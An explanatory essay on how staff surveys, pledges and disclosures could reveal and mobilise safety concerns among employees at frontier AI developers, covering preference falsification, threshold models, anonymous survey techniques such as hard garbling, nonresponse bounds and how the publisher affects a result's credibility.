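# How staff surveys, pledges and disclosures can change safety culture at AI developers

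## Why employees who share a concern may not act on it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Laws and executives set some limits on how these companies work, and so do their staff, who run the tests, see failures first and can object. Some employees worry that their company is taking too much risk, but unvoiced worries change very little. Staff surveys, joint pledges and disclosures to outsiders can bring these worries into the open, which may lead the company to change its practices.

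Concern about the safety of unreleased models appeared widespread at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models are safe to release. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Neither company's spokesperson said how many employees shared these concerns. OpenAI's said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed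 to delays in training a recent model.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the doubt exists at both companies and that people there argue about it, but not how common it is. The sources are people a reporter could reach and who were willing to talk, not a random sample, and some of them work outside the companies. Mills doesn't say what share of staff have the doubt. The word "many" is also the sources' own estimate of what their colleagues think, and such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction, even among people who share an office.

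Other writers repeated the claim the same day in stronger terms. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, described the sources as "dozens of employees". Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, wrote simply that "rank-and-file employees" were worried, but noted that the sources were anonymous. An OpenAI engineer who read only these versions would be more confident about her colleagues' opinions than Mills's reporting justifies.

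### Private views and common knowledge

Safety culture means the shared norms and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody is checking. For example, if an engineer notices that a test run logged only half its results, and nobody else would ever find out, the culture influences whether they rerun the test or record it as passed. Safety climate is what employees say in a survey about how seriously their organisation takes safety at that moment, such as whether they agree that "my manager would back me if I delayed a launch". Climate is much easier to measure, but it can rise sharply in the month after an accident while habits stay the same, so a good climate score is fairly weak evidence of a good culture.

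Suppose a manager asks ten people in a launch meeting whether everyone is comfortable with the date, and a researcher who thinks it reckless says "looks fine to me". This is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating in public a view other than the one held in private, because of social or career pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position she would choose in a secret ballot. Suppose also that eight of the ten privately think the date reckless, but each of them believes the others' nods are sincere and concludes that she is alone in her view. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not.

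Suppose next that each of the ten receives a private message saying that eight of them object. Everyone now knows the figure, which philosophers call mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else has seen it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows until one of them says so aloud. Showing the figure on a screen with all ten in the room would have the same effect. It would make the figure common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

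The extra layers matter whenever people want to act only if others do too. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, gives the example of a rally. Before deciding to go, a person needs to know whether others will be there, so she needs to know that they have heard about it, and they need to know the same about her. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) gives a smaller example, a stag hunt, which is a game where hunters succeed only if enough of them turn up. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are each willing to object to a launch, but only if the other two do too. Ben has talked to both of the others, who have not talked to each other. Ben knows that all three are willing. Ana doesn't know about Chloe, so she keeps quiet, and Ben keeps quiet too because he can work out that Ana doesn't know. One conversation with all three present would solve this, even though Ben would learn nothing new about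 anyone's willingness. Chwe built a formal model on this idea in 1999. As summarized in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, each person in the model acts only if the total number acting reaches her threshold, and she knows the thresholds only of those who have talked to her.

Some field evidence suggests that common knowledge makes a difference. Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias of an audio soap opera against domestic and other violence towards women, conducted in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude. It did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, where each listener knew that others were listening. The study covered only one village, and people who listen together presumably also talk afterwards, so common knowledge may not explain the whole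 effect. Chwe's other main case is Chinese footbinding, which lasted over a thousand years and collapsed within a generation after families began to renounce it in public pledges. That case has no control group, but it points the same way.

### What it costs to say what one thinks

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. His model carries over to a workplace with little change. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, stand for how strongly an employee privately favours a slowdown, and let *S* be the share of colleagues she expects to call for one openly. Her satisfaction from each public position is then:

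- backing the company's plan: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- calling for a slowdown: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

The terms *f* and *F* are the rewards to her reputation for siding with each camp, and each grows with the size of that camp. *N* is what she gains from honesty, and it grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. When she expects more colleagues to speak up, objecting becomes more attractive and backing the plan less so, which means she needs less private conviction to object.

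This example uses made-up values to show the size of the effect. If each reputational reward rises one for one with the share of employees in that camp, and honesty counts double, an employee who expects to be alone speaks up only when *x* is above 0.75. That threshold falls to 0.5 if she expects half her colleagues to speak, and to 0.25 if she expects all of them to. At 0.25, some people who mildly prefer the company's plan will call for a slowdown. A wave of signatures can therefore overstate concern, even though the earlier silence understated it.

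Kuran left out any effect that an individual might have on the outcome because he considered one citizen's influence close to zero. This is less true in an AI company, where losing a few senior researchers could delay a model. His historical evidence also doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views all along. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, and in the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini himself privately expected the Shah to survive. Cases like these show that people were surprised, but they would also have been surprised if opinions had really changed within a year.

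### A hundred people and one changed threshold

Kuran's employee has a point at which she switches. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), published eleven years before Kuran's work, models what happens when many people with such switching points watch one another. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she will, which is the point where her benefits from acting begin to exceed her costs. The main example is a riot, but Granovetter intended the model for any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others make it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a dull lecture.

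Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to object openly to a launch, and each has an action threshold, the number of others who must object before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 objects, which is enough for the person at 1, and those two are enough for the person at 2. This continues until all 100 have objected.

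If the employee whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stays the same, the person at 0 still objects. Nobody else does, because the next two people are each waiting for two others to object first.

In Granovetter's formula, *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people acting at time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or less. The proportion acting stops changing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which happens in the original group only once everyone has joined, but in the altered group when 1 per cent have.

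The average thresholds in the two groups are 49.50 and 49.51. No opinion survey would detect the difference, yet one company has a mass protest and the other has a single protester. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Because near-identical opinions can lead to opposite outcomes, an observer can't infer from a quiet company that its staff are content, or from an uproar that they are unusually radical.

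A person's threshold also depends on more than their opinion. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, whatever they thought of the strike. Two AI researchers may agree about a model's dangers but have different thresholds because one has a work visa that depends on the job and the other has already sold her shares. A survey that measures only how worried people are will therefore miss much of what determines whether they act.

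The knife-edge depends largely on Granovetter's assumption that people act as soon as the number of others acting reaches their threshold, and never before. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as that number approaches the threshold. With their milder noise setting, someone who sees one other person acting will join with a probability of about 45 per cent if their threshold is 2, and about 40 per cent if it is 3. It then hardly matters that nobody has a threshold of 1, because someone with a higher threshold soon acts anyway. They found that most of the unpredictability vanished, and that the effects of such noise grow with the size of the group.

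This is a good reason not to rely on the exact example. But under the same formula, a person with a threshold of 10 has about a 12 per cent chance of acting entirely alone at every step, and can back out later. That chance seems high for somebody risking a career, and a resignation is hard to take back. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of action that doesn't match its members' preferences. They point out that under his original rules, 100 people who each need one companion will wait forever if nobody is willing to start, even though they are far more willing on average than the group in which all 100 act. Granovetter's article contained no empirical test. The few people with low thresholds probably still matter far more than the average threshold does, as does whether the next in line can see them act. In a company that keeps its teams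 apart for security, the person with a threshold of 1 may never hear that anyone has objected.

### Two beliefs and five reasons for inaction

Showing employees what their colleagues think can get them to speak up only if they believe that the data are true and that their colleagues will act on them.

Figures on how many employees are worried can correct pluralistic ignorance only if employees believe them. Suppose a company announces that 15 per cent of its staff are seriously worried, or an anonymous spreadsheet puts the figure at 80 per cent. An employee has reason to doubt either figure, because management would prefer a low one and activists a high one. She must also think that her colleagues believe the figure, or she is back in Ana's position.

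Employees who know that their colleagues share a concern may still not expect them to act on it. An employee may accept that 80 per cent of staff share her concern but expect only five colleagues to do anything about it. If her threshold for acting is 30 colleagues, she will not act. Publishing an accurate figure can make this worse. If staff learn that 80 per cent of them are worried and then see nothing happen for three months, they learn that worried people there don't act. Expecting many colleagues to act can also tempt people to leave the work to others, an effect that simple threshold models omit.

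Nor is fear of standing alone the only reason for doing nothing. The table sets out five, which call for different remedies.

| Why an employee does nothing | What would help |
|---|---|
| She does not share the concern | Evidence and argument about the risk itself |
| She shares it but thinks that others do not | Credible figures on colleagues' private views, visible to all |
| She knows that others share it but fears acting alone | A promise to act that binds only if enough others make it, and protection against retaliation |
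| She thinks a rival company would go ahead anyway | Limits that several companies accept together |
| She has no authority over the decision | A route to the people who decide, and someone independent who can challenge them |

An organiser who misjudges why employees aren't acting will waste the effort. A survey showing overwhelming concern does little to move employees who already know their colleagues are concerned but think a competitor would take their company's place. They have some grounds for thinking so. Wright notes that AI executives argue that if the United States does not build superintelligence, China will. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the leading developers agree in advance on a capability level beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees, but according to Inc. Russia, no agreement yet binds the whole industry.

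Employees who share a concern may lack the authority to act on it, which is a problem of organisation more than of courage. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that a developer make one person responsible for each major risk, give the board oversight of how senior management handles risk, and set up an audit function insulated from peer pressure. They also observed that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk it commits not to exceed, in the way they propose. Without one, an employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous has no written standard by which to judge the decision. The proposal borrows from aviation and nuclear power but doesn't include evidence that these roles would change decisions at an AI company.

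### When silence is agreement

People who campaign on AI risk tend to give too little weight to the first row of the table. Somebody who thinks that nobody should build these models is unlikely to apply to a company that builds them, and an employee who comes to think so can leave. This kind of sorting led to Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Wright recounts that they had left over concerns that OpenAI's leadership was putting market share ahead of safety. Each such departure moves the average view of the remaining staff closer to the company's.

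Many employees who stay may be worried and still agree with the strategy. An employee can rate the danger as very high but want her company to carry on because she thinks a less careful developer would take the lead if it stopped. She isn't hiding an objection when she says nothing at the launch meeting. She may also think that management already understands the concern. Inc. Russia reports, for example, that OpenAI acknowledged on 18 November that it had temporarily halted training of some systems and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Other employees do their jobs well and have never settled on a view about where the work leads.

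Employees also seem to have little reason to hide a fear that their own leaders voice. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for limits. If employees are hiding any views, they are probably narrower ones, such as that all training should stop or that their executives can't be trusted to put safety first. Mills's report doesn't name the people who hold those views, but that doesn't prove they are afraid to speak openly, since confidentiality agreements would keep even a fearless source anonymous.

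Departures can also quieten employees who still share a concern, because those who leave in protest are likely to be the people with the lowest thresholds for acting. If the employees with thresholds of 0 and 1 leave Granovetter's original hundred, none of the remaining 98 act, even though their opinions haven't changed. An outsider therefore can't tell from silence alone whether the remaining employees agree with the company or whether the people who would have acted first have left.

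The most direct way to separate these explanations is to put the same question to two randomly chosen halves of the staff, with names attached to the answers in one half and identities strongly protected in the other. If silence reflects agreement, the answers should match; if people are hiding their real views, the protected half should be noticeably more critical. The question has to be about the strategy ("should the company train its next model on the present schedule?") rather than worry in general, because employees who are worried but support the strategy would otherwise be counted as hidden opponents. Employees should also guess how their colleagues will answer. If most people hold a view but guess that few others do, pluralistic ignorance is present, whatever its cause.

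The timing of objections can also help show whether employees had been holding back or have changed their minds. Suppose ten respected colleagues object openly, or a new law protects those who do, and many others follow within a week although nobody has learnt anything new about the models. That would suggest they had been holding back. If objections rise only after a new safety incident, people have more likely changed their minds. A sudden rush is imperfect evidence, since people who never objected in private also join the bandwagon Kuran describes. Aggregate comparisons with earlier confidential answers could show how much of the concern was there before.

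Interviews conducted after a protest has succeeded are the weakest evidence of what employees thought beforehand. By then the causes of the protest look obvious, and people who had been content have a reason to remember themselves as always having been worried. Anyone who wants to know what a company's employees privately think has to ask them while speaking up is still risky.

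## How to survey staff so that they answer truthfully

Interviews with worried employees can show what the worries are, but not how many people share them. In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described what employees had told Gladstone in private. One thought their lab had too little in place to contain the system it expected to build soon. Many technical staff doubted that their lab's security could stop a skilled attacker from stealing its models. Gladstone withheld names and employers because many of these people expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Readers couldn't tell whether 5 per cent or 60 per cent of these employees' colleagues agreed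 with them, and they still can't tell from Mills's reporting more than two years later.

A staff survey can give useful answers if enough people respond and say what they think. Whoever runs one has to choose who sends it, whom to include, what to ask and how to protect the answers. The choice of sender comes first, because careful wording won't win over an employee who distrusts the sender.

### Who asks

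The employer can run a staff survey most easily, since it has a full staff list and can set aside working time, and it can act on what it learns. But it also decides who gets promoted, and it can often see what people do on their work laptops. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. People with that fear have little reason to be more candid on a form that goes to the same managers.

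Developers survey their own staff, but usually about what a model can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report released with the model in February 2026) describes a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tooling, and Anthropic used this result in judging whether the model had crossed a capability threshold in the company's safety policy. Some of the 16 had first given answers that pointed the other way, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. That is reasonable with a small panel of experts, where one misread question can change the result. If the question had been whether management takes too many risks, the same follow-up would have felt like pressure to change their answers.

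An outside nonprofit has no power over employees' careers, but it may have a stake in the survey's result. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), for example, surveyed AI company staff in 2026. The Information describes it as a Berlin organisation founded to research and advocate for whistleblower protections at AI companies. A finding that staff are afraid to speak would help its case. This doesn't make the survey dishonest, but it gives a sceptical manager an easy reason to ignore it, and contented employees may not bother to answer.

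A university has less of a stake in the results and answers to an ethics board, but most employees won't have heard of the researchers. Working through a body that people already trust can help. *Surveying Vulnerable Populations* (2020) describes a survey about digital threats that researchers distributed to civil society employees with help from TechSoup, an organisation with its own network of nonprofits.

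Splitting the survey work between the company and a university seems best. The company supplies the staff list, the university collects and keeps the answers, and management and staff agree on the questions beforehand. The contract should let the university publish whatever it finds, because otherwise the company could suppress a bad result.

### Whom to include

Whoever runs the survey should define "staff" before anyone sees the answers. Contractors who label dangerous outputs may know more about a model's failures than the sales team, and including or excluding either group can move the result by several points. Former staff need a separate questionnaire. They can explain why they left, but if their answers were added to the total, it would no longer describe the company as it is now.

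Sharing a survey link in a group chat is a bad idea because the people in the chat may not represent the rest of the staff. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, a colleague wrote in one such chat that he had only said what they had all been saying, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), but "all" there means the people in the chat. A survey of 500 randomly chosen employees, with repeated reminders, would give a far better picture of the company than one of 500 volunteers who followed a link from a friend.

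### Proving employment without giving a name

An outside surveyor also has to know that respondents work where they claim to. Otherwise one person could fill in the form many times to make the company look bad or good. A work email address is the obvious proof, but it usually contains the respondent's name.

AIWI's survey was open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI promises not to use cookies or track IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. It advises people to answer on a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. Coventry University helped to develop the survey, and its ethics board approved the structure and questions.

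To keep impostors out, AIWI recruits through what it calls verified entry points, so how someone reached the survey is some evidence of where they work. It also asks about trivial details that only an insider should know. It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory responses at the end.

AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says that these checks include monitoring metadata on survey completion, which would be information such as when someone started and how long each page took. Perhaps AIWI means that it collects nothing that could identify a person, in which case both statements could be true, but an employee deciding whether to take part can't tell. A start time could help identify her if her employer's network recorded a visit to the survey site at the same minute. An exact list of what AIWI stores, how long it keeps it and who can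 see it would reassure her more than the word "anonymous" does.

The checks are also fairly weak, since somebody who left last year would probably pass the insider questions. The survey can't establish what share of any one developer's staff is worried, because respondents may skip the company question and outsiders don't know how many people were invited. It could still show which obstacles come up most often, which is closer to what AIWI wants, since it says it is studying barriers to speaking up and won't rank companies. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results by late November 2026.

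A survey can verify that respondents are employees without linking their names to their answers. Suppose the university puts 2,000 one-time codes into identical sealed envelopes and shuffles them, and a staff representative gives one to each person who shows a badge. The representative knows who took an envelope but not which code was in it, and the university sees the codes and answers but no names. Nobody can answer twice, and everyone knows how many people could have answered. Companies whose staff are spread over several countries can use a digital equivalent called a blind signature.

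### What to ask

A question about a specific decision reveals more than one about worry in general. Three questions would cover most of what an organiser needs to know:

- one's own view: "Should the company delay training its next flagship model until outside experts have checked its safeguards? Yes / No"
- one's guess about colleagues: "Out of every 100 people who work here, how many do you think would answer yes to that question?"
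- the conditions for acting: "Suppose colleagues were requesting this delay in a signed statement that everyone in the company could read. How many would have to sign before you did? None, I would go first / 10 / 50 / 200 / 1,000 / I would not sign however many did"

If 60 per cent of staff say yes to the delay but their average guess of how many colleagues would is 25 per cent, they are underestimating support, which is a form of pluralistic ignorance. Showing them the real figure might make a difference. If the average guess is 58 per cent, they already know. Asking for a number avoids arguments about what "most" means. The survey should ask for respondents' own views before their guesses, so that thinking about colleagues doesn't influence their answers.

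The signing question gives a rough picture of Granovetter's thresholds. Suppose that 8 people would go first and another 150 would sign once 10 had done so. The statement would stop at 8 signatures, but two more people willing to go first would bring in the 150. People probably overstate their courage on a form, so an organiser should treat the figures as optimistic. A follow-up question can ask what else people would need before signing, with options such as written protection against dismissal or the same delay at a rival company. The replies would help separate people who are afraid from those who think a competitor would go ahead anyway.

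The survey should be short, and a dozen employees should try it first and explain aloud what they took each question to mean. *Surveying Vulnerable Populations* lists several faults in its own survey, including its length, its terminology and questions that didn't apply to the respondent. At an AI developer, "safeguards" may mean locked-down servers to a security engineer and refusal training to a researcher. Emailing people gift cards for their time undoes their anonymity, so the organisers could instead donate to charity for each completed form.

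### How answers give people away

Leaving out names doesn't make a survey anonymous if the other answers identify the person. Suppose a survey of 2,000 employees asks for team (20 options), grade (5), length of service (4) and office (3). There are 1,200 possible combinations, so each one matches fewer than two people on average. A manager who sees that one senior member of the London interpretability team wants to halt training can tell who it is.

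To keep individual answers private, companies usually publish no figure for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. But if a company publishes the total and the figures for 19 of its 20 teams, anyone can work out the missing team's figure by subtraction. A team above the minimum can also be exposed: if all twelve members say yes, the published figure reveals how each of them answered. Written comments are even riskier because colleagues recognise one another's phrasing and favourite subjects.

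Dropping the question about which team people work on solves much of this, but then nobody can see whether the worry is spread through the company or concentrated among the people who test the models. Those two results would need quite different responses.

A company can also expose respondents by acting on their answers. Suppose several members of an eight-person team report that a safety test was skipped, and the company audits that team the following week. Their manager will guess that someone on the team complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes that auditors pick some of their targets at random, so that an audit no longer proves that anybody reported anything. The paper is about outside auditors choosing which organisations to inspect, but a company could do the same with its teams, although some of the audits would find nothing.

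### Hard garbling

Even a well-designed survey depends on staff believing that their answers won't leak. A method called hard garbling makes a leaked answer much less damaging.

1. The surveyor picks a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the risky answer, and a flip rate, written π. Here π is 0.2.
2. Before anyone answers, the surveyor explains the rule: the system records every "yes" as "yes", and also turns a random one in five of the "no" answers into "yes".
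3. People answer, and the system keeps only the garbled version. Someone who finds a "yes" next to a name can't be sure whether the person or the system produced it.
4. The surveyor corrects the total for the flips.

The correction is simple. If a share *s* of respondents said yes, the recorded share *r* consists of those people plus the flipped part of the rest:

*r* = *s* + π(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*r* − π)/(1 − π)

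Suppose 500 people respond, and 150 of them say yes. The system flips 70 of the 350 "no" answers, so it records 220 "yes" answers, or 44 per cent. The formula gives (0.44 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.30, which is the share who said yes. It recovers only the answers people gave, so if some worried people still say no, the result will be too low.

Garbling makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth by chance, would be 2.0 percentage points with 500 direct answers. With garbling it is √(0.44 × 0.56/500)/0.8, or about 2.8 points, and getting back to 2.0 would take around 920 respondents. The surveyor can recover some of the lost precision with blocked garbling, which flips exactly one in five records, chosen in advance, instead of leaving each flip to chance. This lowers the error to about 2.3 points but protects people a little less.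 A manager who knows that the system chose exactly two of a team's ten records to flip, and who sees three "yes" answers, can infer that at least one of them is real.

Garbling also protects staff less when the view is common. In the example, 150 of the 220 recorded "yes" answers are genuine, so a manager who assumed that a recorded "yes" was genuine would be right about 68 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of staff had answered yes before garbling, the figure would be 21 per cent. Raising the flip rate to 0.5 would cut the 68 per cent to 46 but raise the standard error to 4.3 points.

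An older method lets the respondent add the noise. In randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, she might roll a die in private, say yes if she gets a 1 or 2, and answer truthfully otherwise. She doesn't have to trust anyone's software. But a frightened person who rolls a 1 can still say no, and if enough people do so, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) showed in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that in theory the method is no better than asking directly. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling beat direct questions, but randomized response also worked better than the theory predicts. In the working paper, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) concluded that organisations can't use randomized response systematically because people learn over time to answer strategically.

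### The experiment in two garment factories

The best field evidence for hard garbling comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), a study done with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employed more than 25,000 people. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors were treating workers. Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University telephoned workers at two of the manufacturer's plants outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They interviewed 2,245 people, 63 per cent of those they tried to reach.

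The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some workers got direct questions, while others got hard garbling with a flip rate of 20 per cent. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. The table gives the estimated share of workers who reported each kind of treatment, pooling the versions with direct questions and pooling those with garbling.

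| Reported treatment by supervisor | Direct questions | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The headline increases are larger, at 290 per cent for physical harassment, 271 per cent for sexual harassment and 45 per cent for threats. These compare garbling with the plainest version of the survey, in which only 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment. That is six people in a group of about 400, so a few more reports would have changed the percentage increase a lot. The increase in percentage points, between 4 and 5 for each kind of treatment, is a better guide, but it is also uncertain. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in slides on the same experiment, used the more cautious standard errors they had planned in advance. With those, the increase for physical harassment could plausibly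 be anywhere from just under 1 point to 8 points.

Chatting with workers before the survey questions had no clear effect on average. It may have encouraged women and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the questions about workers' teams didn't clearly help either. The manufacturer had supplied the phone numbers, so workers may have assumed it could find out who they were anyway.

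Boudreau and colleagues tested whether workers said yes because the explanation confused them or because it made the researchers sound trustworthy. Before the harassment questions, they asked workers two questions to check that they understood the method, and nearly 9 per cent got at least one wrong. Counting all of these workers as having said no shrank the effects to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The researchers also asked everyone directly whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave, another sensitive subject. Workers who had just answered under garbling were no more likely than the others to say yes, which suggests that the protection itself had led them to say yes about harassment.

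The method can also fail easily. In the experiment, one interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of her interviews.

Most versions of the survey recorded each worker's team, so the researchers could estimate how harassment was distributed across teams. About 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told senior management that firing every offender would be very costly and that changing managers' behaviour might cost less. They couldn't have based that advice on a company-wide percentage alone, because it doesn't show how many teams are affected.

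### Would it work at an AI developer?

The survey method used to measure harassment in Bangladesh would probably work to some extent at AI developers, but nobody seems to have tried it there, and the differences are large. Staff asked whether to delay a model would be giving an opinion rather than reporting something that happened to them, and an organised group could agree to say yes for effect. The Bangladesh researchers assumed that nobody invented harassment, which was reasonable given the stigma. Chassang and Zehnder found that false accusations in the laboratory biased their estimates slightly but persistently, and the bias could be much larger in a heated dispute over a launch.

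It is also unclear which answer is riskier to give. On a team where everybody talks about catastrophe, people may be more afraid to say "no, I think we're fine". Hard garbling doesn't protect people who answer "no", because it never changes a "yes" to a "no", so every recorded "no" is genuine. A survey in a divided company might need to change some answers in both directions, which makes the results less precise.

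Earning trust is a different problem with AI engineers than with the garment workers, who had less than seven years of schooling on average and took the interviewer's word for how the system worked. Engineers would want to read the code, and would notice that a web server receives the real answer before garbling it. The surveyor could publish the code and have the respondent's own device garble the answer. *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* addresses the same problem, and notes that the parties to a poll often trust one another less than those in an election. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomized response may be preferable in a one-off survey by an organisation that people don't know well, because it lets respondents control the noise. That describes an outside group surveying several developers once, but a university that returns every six months could earn enough trust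 to use hard garbling.

Garbling also limits follow-up questions. Asking "did you report it?" makes no sense if the system made up the "yes" before it, and the Bangladesh researchers had to leave that question out of the garbled versions. Garbling suits one or two yes-or-no questions, such as the one about delaying training. The question that asks staff to guess about their colleagues is less sensitive and doesn't need it.

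A regular survey may bring new problems as people adapt. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might retaliate more harshly once they can't tell who complained, and that workers might start accusing managers who had behaved well. Boudreau (2026) registered a larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, that might settle some of this. The plan is to survey 5,377 workers in three to five Bangladeshi factories, compare different flip rates and ask workers which they prefer. The registration contains no results yet.

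In the meantime, a developer could split its staff at random, asking one half the question about delay directly and using garbling to protect the other half's answers. If 20 per cent say yes when asked directly and the estimate from the garbled half is 35 per cent, many staff are probably hiding their opposition out of fear. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of that gap would be about 3.3 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points but might well explain a gap of 5.

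### The people who don't answer

These methods don't help with staff who don't respond. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, 600 of them answer, and 70 per cent of those, or 420 people, say that they are worried. The true share of worried staff could be anywhere from 21 per cent, if nobody among the other 1,400 is worried, to 91 per cent (1,820 people), if all of them are, and the answers alone can't narrow this range.

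A press release would probably give 70 per cent with a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin is correct only if the 600 who replied are like a random sample of the staff, but they chose whether to reply. The 70 per cent could be too high or too low, because worried people may be the keenest to answer or the most afraid to. The range of possible figures for the whole staff is always as wide as the share who didn't respond, so getting more replies matters more than refining the questions. With 1,800 replies and the same 70 per cent, the range would be 63 to 73 per cent.

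The Bangladesh researchers knew more about the workers they missed because they started from the employer's own list. They knew that most of these workers hadn't answered the phone, and that 96 per cent of those they reached had agreed to take part. They could also check that teams reporting more harassment weren't noticeably harder to survey.

A developer can narrow the range by concentrating its follow-up on a random sample of the staff who didn't answer. Suppose it picks 100 of the 1,400 and, through repeated personal invitations, gets 80 to answer, of whom 32 are worried. Depending on the views of the other 20, between 32 and 52 per cent of the missing staff are worried. The share for the whole company is then between 43 and 57 per cent, before allowing for chance in who was picked. That range is much narrower than 21 to 91 per cent, and well below the 70 per cent among the original respondents.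 The envelope system makes this follow-up possible because the representative's list shows who never collected a code without revealing anyone's answers. If a follow-up isn't feasible, the safest claim is that at least 420 staff are worried.

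## How to publish the results so that staff believe them

Staff may not believe the results of even a careful survey if they distrust the person reporting them. Suppose a developer's chief executive emails all staff to say that only 20 per cent of them are worried about the launch schedule. An employee who distrusts him may expect that he would have sent much the same email if the figure had been 70 per cent. If so, the email gives her almost no reason to change her mind.

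### What a reassuring figure is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the chief executive's motives matter. Suppose staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that most of their colleagues are worried. They expect management to publish a reassuring figure whenever most staff aren't worried, and to find a way to publish one 60 per cent of the time even when most are. A reassuring figure should then lower their estimate only to about 38 per cent.

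Imagine 200 such companies, 100 with a worried majority and 100 without. Management issues a reassuring figure at 60 of the first hundred and at all of the second, which makes 160 companies. Of these, 60 (37.5 per cent) have a worried majority. A reassuring figure therefore lowers the staff's estimate of the chance of a worried majority only from 50 per cent to 37.5.

Now suppose an outside body, such as a university, holds the answers and publishes the result, and staff think it misreports 5 per cent of the time, in either direction. They would expect it to publish reassuring figures at 5 of the 100 companies where most staff are worried and at 95 of the 100 where most are not. Their estimate of the chance that most colleagues are worried despite a reassuring figure therefore falls to 5 per cent.

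Staff would believe an alarming figure from management, because management had a reason to hide it. In the example, management issues one at 40 of the companies where most staff are worried and at none of the companies where most aren't. The table also includes activists, who have the opposite motive. They always publish an alarming figure when most staff are worried, and they publish one 60 per cent of the time when most aren't.

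| Publisher | After a reassuring figure | After an alarming figure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 37.5% | 100% |
| Custodian | 5% | 95% |
| Activists | 0% | 62.5% |

*Estimated chance that most staff are worried, starting from 50%.*

Management may not always want reassuring results. Some AI executives talk openly about the dangers of their own models, and a company may like to show regulators that its staff take the risk seriously. In that case, an alarming answer to "are you worried about AI?" would do management little harm, so it would be weaker evidence that the survey was reported honestly. Results showing that staff want to delay the next training run are more believable, because they are still awkward for management.

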